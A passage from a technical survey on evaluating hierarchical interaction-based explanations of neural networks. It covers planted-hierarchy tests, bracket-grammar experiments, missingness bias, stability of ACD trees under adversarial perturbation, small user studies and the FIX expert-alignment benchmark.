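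Two trees can reach the same correct scores, but one may take more model runs than the other. Take a row of eight pixels in which pixels 4 and 5 form the object. Repeated halving first cuts between them, giving all eight pixels a score of 0.125. It needs 26 runs to isolate the two object pixels, besides the runs on the empty and full inputs. A tree that follows colour could first cut off pixels 1 to 3 and then separate 4 and 5 from the rest. It would reach the exact scores, 0.5 for each object pixel and 0 for the others, after 6 runs.

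The convergence curves repeat E2 with different budgets and measure this advantage on real object outlines. They are good evidence for preferring colour to a grid when the model uses the whole object. They aren't evidence for or against trees built from the model's responses, because every interaction would be zero, and a procedure that merges the most strongly interacting groups would have to merge at random.

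### Planting a known hierarchy

A decisive test would use models whose groups are known in advance. The first model in the bird-and-branch example is a small case. It pairs patch a with c and b with d, so a tree that separates the bird from the branch recovers neither pair.

The score could be the share of planted groups that appear in the tree, leaving out single features and the whole input, which every tree contains. All methods should get the same budget of model runs, covering both building the tree and scoring it, so that the methods that query the model most don't have an unfair advantage. The researchers would also have to vary where the planted groups lie. The table shows what to expect if the arguments for each approach are correct.

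| Planted groups | Grid | Colour tree | Tree from responses | List of interacting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match regions of one colour | misses most | recovers them | recovers them with enough runs | recovers them with enough runs |
| Cross colour borders | misses most | misses most | recovers them with enough runs | recovers them with enough runs |
| Overlap | cannot recover all | cannot recover all | cannot recover all | recovers them with enough runs |
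| None (no interactions) | returns a tree anyway | returns a tree anyway | returns a tree anyway | returns an empty list |

The main unknown is how many model runs are enough. A colour tree needs no model runs to build, so it could perform better with 100 runs even if a tree built from the model's responses performs better with 10,000. Groups that only partly match colours would be especially informative because they would show how much error in the colour tree is acceptable before it becomes worth querying the model to build a tree. The case without interactions would show whether a method can indicate that no tree is better than another.

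This would test the methods. A method that passes would still have to be run on real networks to find out which row of the table describes them.

The closest existing example of such a test uses the 2,048 artificial models in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*. It scores how well a method recovers groups, but it does not score a whole nested tree. It showed that HEDGE fails completely on inputs that can replace each other, which deletion tests had not revealed.

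### Networks trained on known rules

A hand-written function gives a sensible output for every mask, but a trained network may not. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, therefore plant rules in the training data. They generate strings from a small grammar, corrupt some of them slightly, and train networks to distinguish the correct strings from the corrupted ones. The networks reach 100% accuracy on the training and test strings, which is good evidence that they have learned the rule rather than a shortcut.

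In one of these artificial languages, brackets of two types have to nest correctly, as in "([])[]". An interaction method should find that each bracket interacts most strongly with its partner. The score is the partner's average position in the ranking of interactions, where 1 means always at the top and random guessing scores about 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. In that test, a word's partner is the word it depends on grammatically, according to a parser.

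| Method | Brackets, replaced by zeros | Brackets, replaced by the other type | Brackets, plausible replacements | English, replaced by zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding both features | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.702 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.746 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.741 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | 0.577 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – |

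The two Shapley indices average a pair's interaction over many contexts. Integrated Hessians sums second derivatives between a baseline and the input. Archipelago sorts interacting features into sets, then scores each set separately.

The choice of baseline matters more than the choice between the best methods. The Shapley interaction index finds every partner when masked brackets are replaced with the other type, but does little better than chance when they are replaced with zeros, which the network never saw during training. Replacing a bracket with the other type works well because changing one bracket makes a correct string incorrect, but changing its partner too makes it correct again. If the output is 1 for a correct string and 0 otherwise, then with everything else visible, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for partners and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair.

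This baseline works only because the researchers know the rule, and English has no equivalent. Zeros did poorly on brackets but gave some of the best results on English, where replacing words at random according to their frequency often did worse. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest either that the results for artificial languages don't carry over to English or that RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than they expected. The English test can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the correct interactions. They also point out that no single hierarchy captures every aspect of natural language.

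The study scores only pairs, but nested brackets form a tree, so the same networks could also test whether a method recovers whole trees. Larger grammars could supply more varied trees. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) trains language models on text from large known grammars, and *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) uses controlled artificial grammars whose parse trees are not part of the training data. In both cases, each sentence's tree is known. But a network can often predict the next word without using the full tree, so researchers would first have to show that the network depends on it.

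### Masked inputs and the trees built from them

The bracket results are an example of missingness bias, the distortion that arises when parts of the input are missing and the model was not designed for that. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes this bias as a threat to the reliability of popular explanation methods. It can persist in models trained on large photo datasets such as ImageNet, and it is not known how the bias varies with the data and the type of network.

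The bias can be worse for a tree than for the scores of single features. Suppose a model treats sentence fragments as badly written and lowers its output by 1.5 whenever only some of the words are visible. For "not very good", this changes the interactions as follows:

| Pair | Interaction without the bias | Interaction with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 | 2.5 |
| not very | 0 | 1.5 |
| not good | −3 | −1.5 |

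A rule that merges the pair with the strongest interaction, whatever its sign and position, would now start with "very good" instead of "not good". The Shapley values don't change. Each word loses 1.5 when it comes first, because the empty input becomes a fragment, and gains 1.5 when it comes last, because the fragment becomes a full sentence. The two cases are equally frequent, so they cancel. A test based on the word scores would therefore miss the bias, even though it has changed the tree.

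Methods that merge features from the bottom up are particularly vulnerable to erratic network responses to masked inputs, because their earliest merges often depend on the inputs with the most missing. Zhou and colleagues' O-Shap, for example, bases its merges on images with only one region visible. If the network responds erratically to these images, the errors affect every later level. Measuring interactions with the rest of the input visible gives the network more natural images, but it can miss groups of three or more features that can substitute for one another, since hiding two of them changes nothing while a third remains visible.

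One remedy is to replace hidden features with plausible content. This worked almost perfectly on bracket strings, but Jumelet and Zuidema could list every possible string, which is impossible for English or photographs. A generative model can supply the replacements instead, although it may partly restore the information the mask was meant to hide. Retraining the network on masked inputs also helps it handle them, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

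*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* proposes MCal, a remedy that needs less computation. It calibrates the outputs of any model to make feature-based explanations more reliable. It only addresses missingness bias, so other biases in the model or data may remain. For trees, correcting the outputs can also change the interactions. Suppose two regions score 1 each on their own and 2 together, so they don't interact. If a correction leaves the individual scores unchanged but lowers the joint score to 1.5, the interaction becomes −0.5. The corrected value may be closer to the truth, but a researcher should at least report which groups appear both with and without the correction.

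### Stability under attack

A tree that changes completely after a tiny change to the input is hard to trust. Singh and colleagues tested how stable ACD's trees are on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), using five adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to mislead the network. For 100 predictions per attack, they correlated the order in which pixels joined the tree before the attack with the order after it. For comparison, they ran the same merging procedure with scores from occlusion, which hides a group of pixels and records the drop in the network's output.

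| Attack | ACD | Merging by occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | 0.590 | 0.131 |

ACD is clearly more stable than the alternative, and since both use the same merging procedure, the difference must come from the scores. But the correlation measures similarity in the order in which pixels join, not in the groups they form. If pixels join in the order a, b, c, d, they may have joined a single group one at a time, or they may have formed {a, b} and {c, d} separately. Comparing the share of groups that survive the attack would be a better test of the hierarchy.

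Singh and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of an image and largely ignores spurious noise, but its stability under attack doesn't establish this. A tree built from a fixed grid would be perfectly stable under any attack, whatever the network does. A successful attack also changes the prediction, so something in the network's computation has changed, and a faithful tree should perhaps reflect that. Stability is more convincing alongside evidence that the tree does change when the network does, for instance after someone randomises its weights.

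### Preference, trust and better decisions

Singh and colleagues also ran a user study with eleven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning class. In one task, the students had to identify the more accurate of two networks from explanations of two predictions. The less accurate network was a copy of the other with some of its weights randomly shuffled, which reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 42.8% to 32.3%. Each network got one of the two predictions right, so the students couldn't just choose the one that gave correct answers.

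On ImageNet, ACD was the only method that helped the students do better than chance, but its advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15). On movie reviews, ACD did significantly better than Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than contextual decomposition, the earlier scoring method it builds on. This last comparison is the most relevant to the value of a hierarchy, because contextual decomposition has none. On handwritten digits, ACD did about as well as the other methods.

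The study was too small to detect moderate effects. Each student answered three questions for every combination of method and dataset, which gives 33 answers per combination. Even if the answers were independent, two methods would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

The students also ranked the methods by how much each explanation made them trust the network. ACD had an average rank of 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was the best, and its lead over every other method was significant on ImageNet and movie reviews (p < 0.005). On digits, it was significant only against occlusion. But all the predictions in this task were correct, so an explanation that makes people trust every prediction would rank just as high. The result therefore doesn't show that ACD helps people decide when to trust a network.

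For ShapBPT, Rashid and colleagues showed 20 graduate students the same four images (a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench). For each image, the students ranked four explanations of ResNet50's prediction by helpfulness, which gave 80 rankings. The students had a technical background in machine learning but no detailed knowledge of explanation methods.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank (1 is best) | p-value against ShapBPT |
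|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| Grid | 6% | 3.24 | 0.000081 |

ShapBPT was clearly ahead only of the grid. Participants said they preferred its maps because they were crisp and had little noise. That helps if people have to read the maps, but the participants couldn't know which pixels ResNet50 had used, so they could judge how clear a map was but not how accurate. Rashid and colleagues describe the study as small and preliminary. The larger study of DSEG-LIME also asked people to rank explanations rather than use them to solve a task.

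A more useful study would show all participants the same feature scores but show only half of them the tree. It would then ask everyone to predict the model's output when a particular word or region is missing. If the tree shows how the model combines features, participants who see it should predict better. Few existing datasets suit realistic tasks. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of more than 50 language datasets that found only four suitable for testing explanations with human users and realistic tasks.

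### Groups that experts recognise

The FIX benchmark compares groups of features with groups that experts use. Its six datasets include abdominal surgery images, chest X-rays, supernovae and polite language. It scores each feature by how well the groups containing it match the experts' criteria on average, then averages these scores over all features. On the two medical datasets, a group's match is its highest IoU with any reference region. Surgeons marked the organs in the surgery images, and a segmentation model outlined the anatomy in the X-rays.

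| Groups | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| SAM masks | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Grid of patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |

Segmenting by content beats the grid on both datasets, which supports taking groups from the input if the aim is to match expert concepts. But on the surgery images, a single group containing everything beats every method. That group's IoU with a region is the share of the image that the region covers, so it scores 0.465 mostly because the largest marked region is big.

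The score for politeness has the opposite bias. It compares words with categories such as gratitude and apology, and a group's match is the average similarity of its words to the category that fits the group best. If each word is its own group, each can match a different category, so splitting a phrase into words can never lower the score. Single words scored highest, at 0.685, compared with 0.635 for phrases and 0.611 for sentences, but this may reflect the formula more than what experts find meaningful.

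Scoring a whole tree this way would also be misleading. Suppose experts divide four features into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a tree contains exactly these groups. Each feature also belongs to a group of one and to the whole input, both of which have an IoU of 0.5 with the expert group. The tree's score is therefore (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.67, although it contains everything the experts asked for. It would make more sense to take each expert group, find the closest group in the tree and average those matches, which would give this tree a perfect score. (*T-FIX* (2025), a later benchmark for explanations written in text, keeps the original formula when it describes FIX.)

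Even with a better formula, the benchmark would measure agreement with experts. That agreement is useful when a surgeon has to understand an explanation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same groups. For example, a tree could contain every organ in the surgery images and still poorly explain a network that recognises safe regions partly by the position of the surgeon's instruments.
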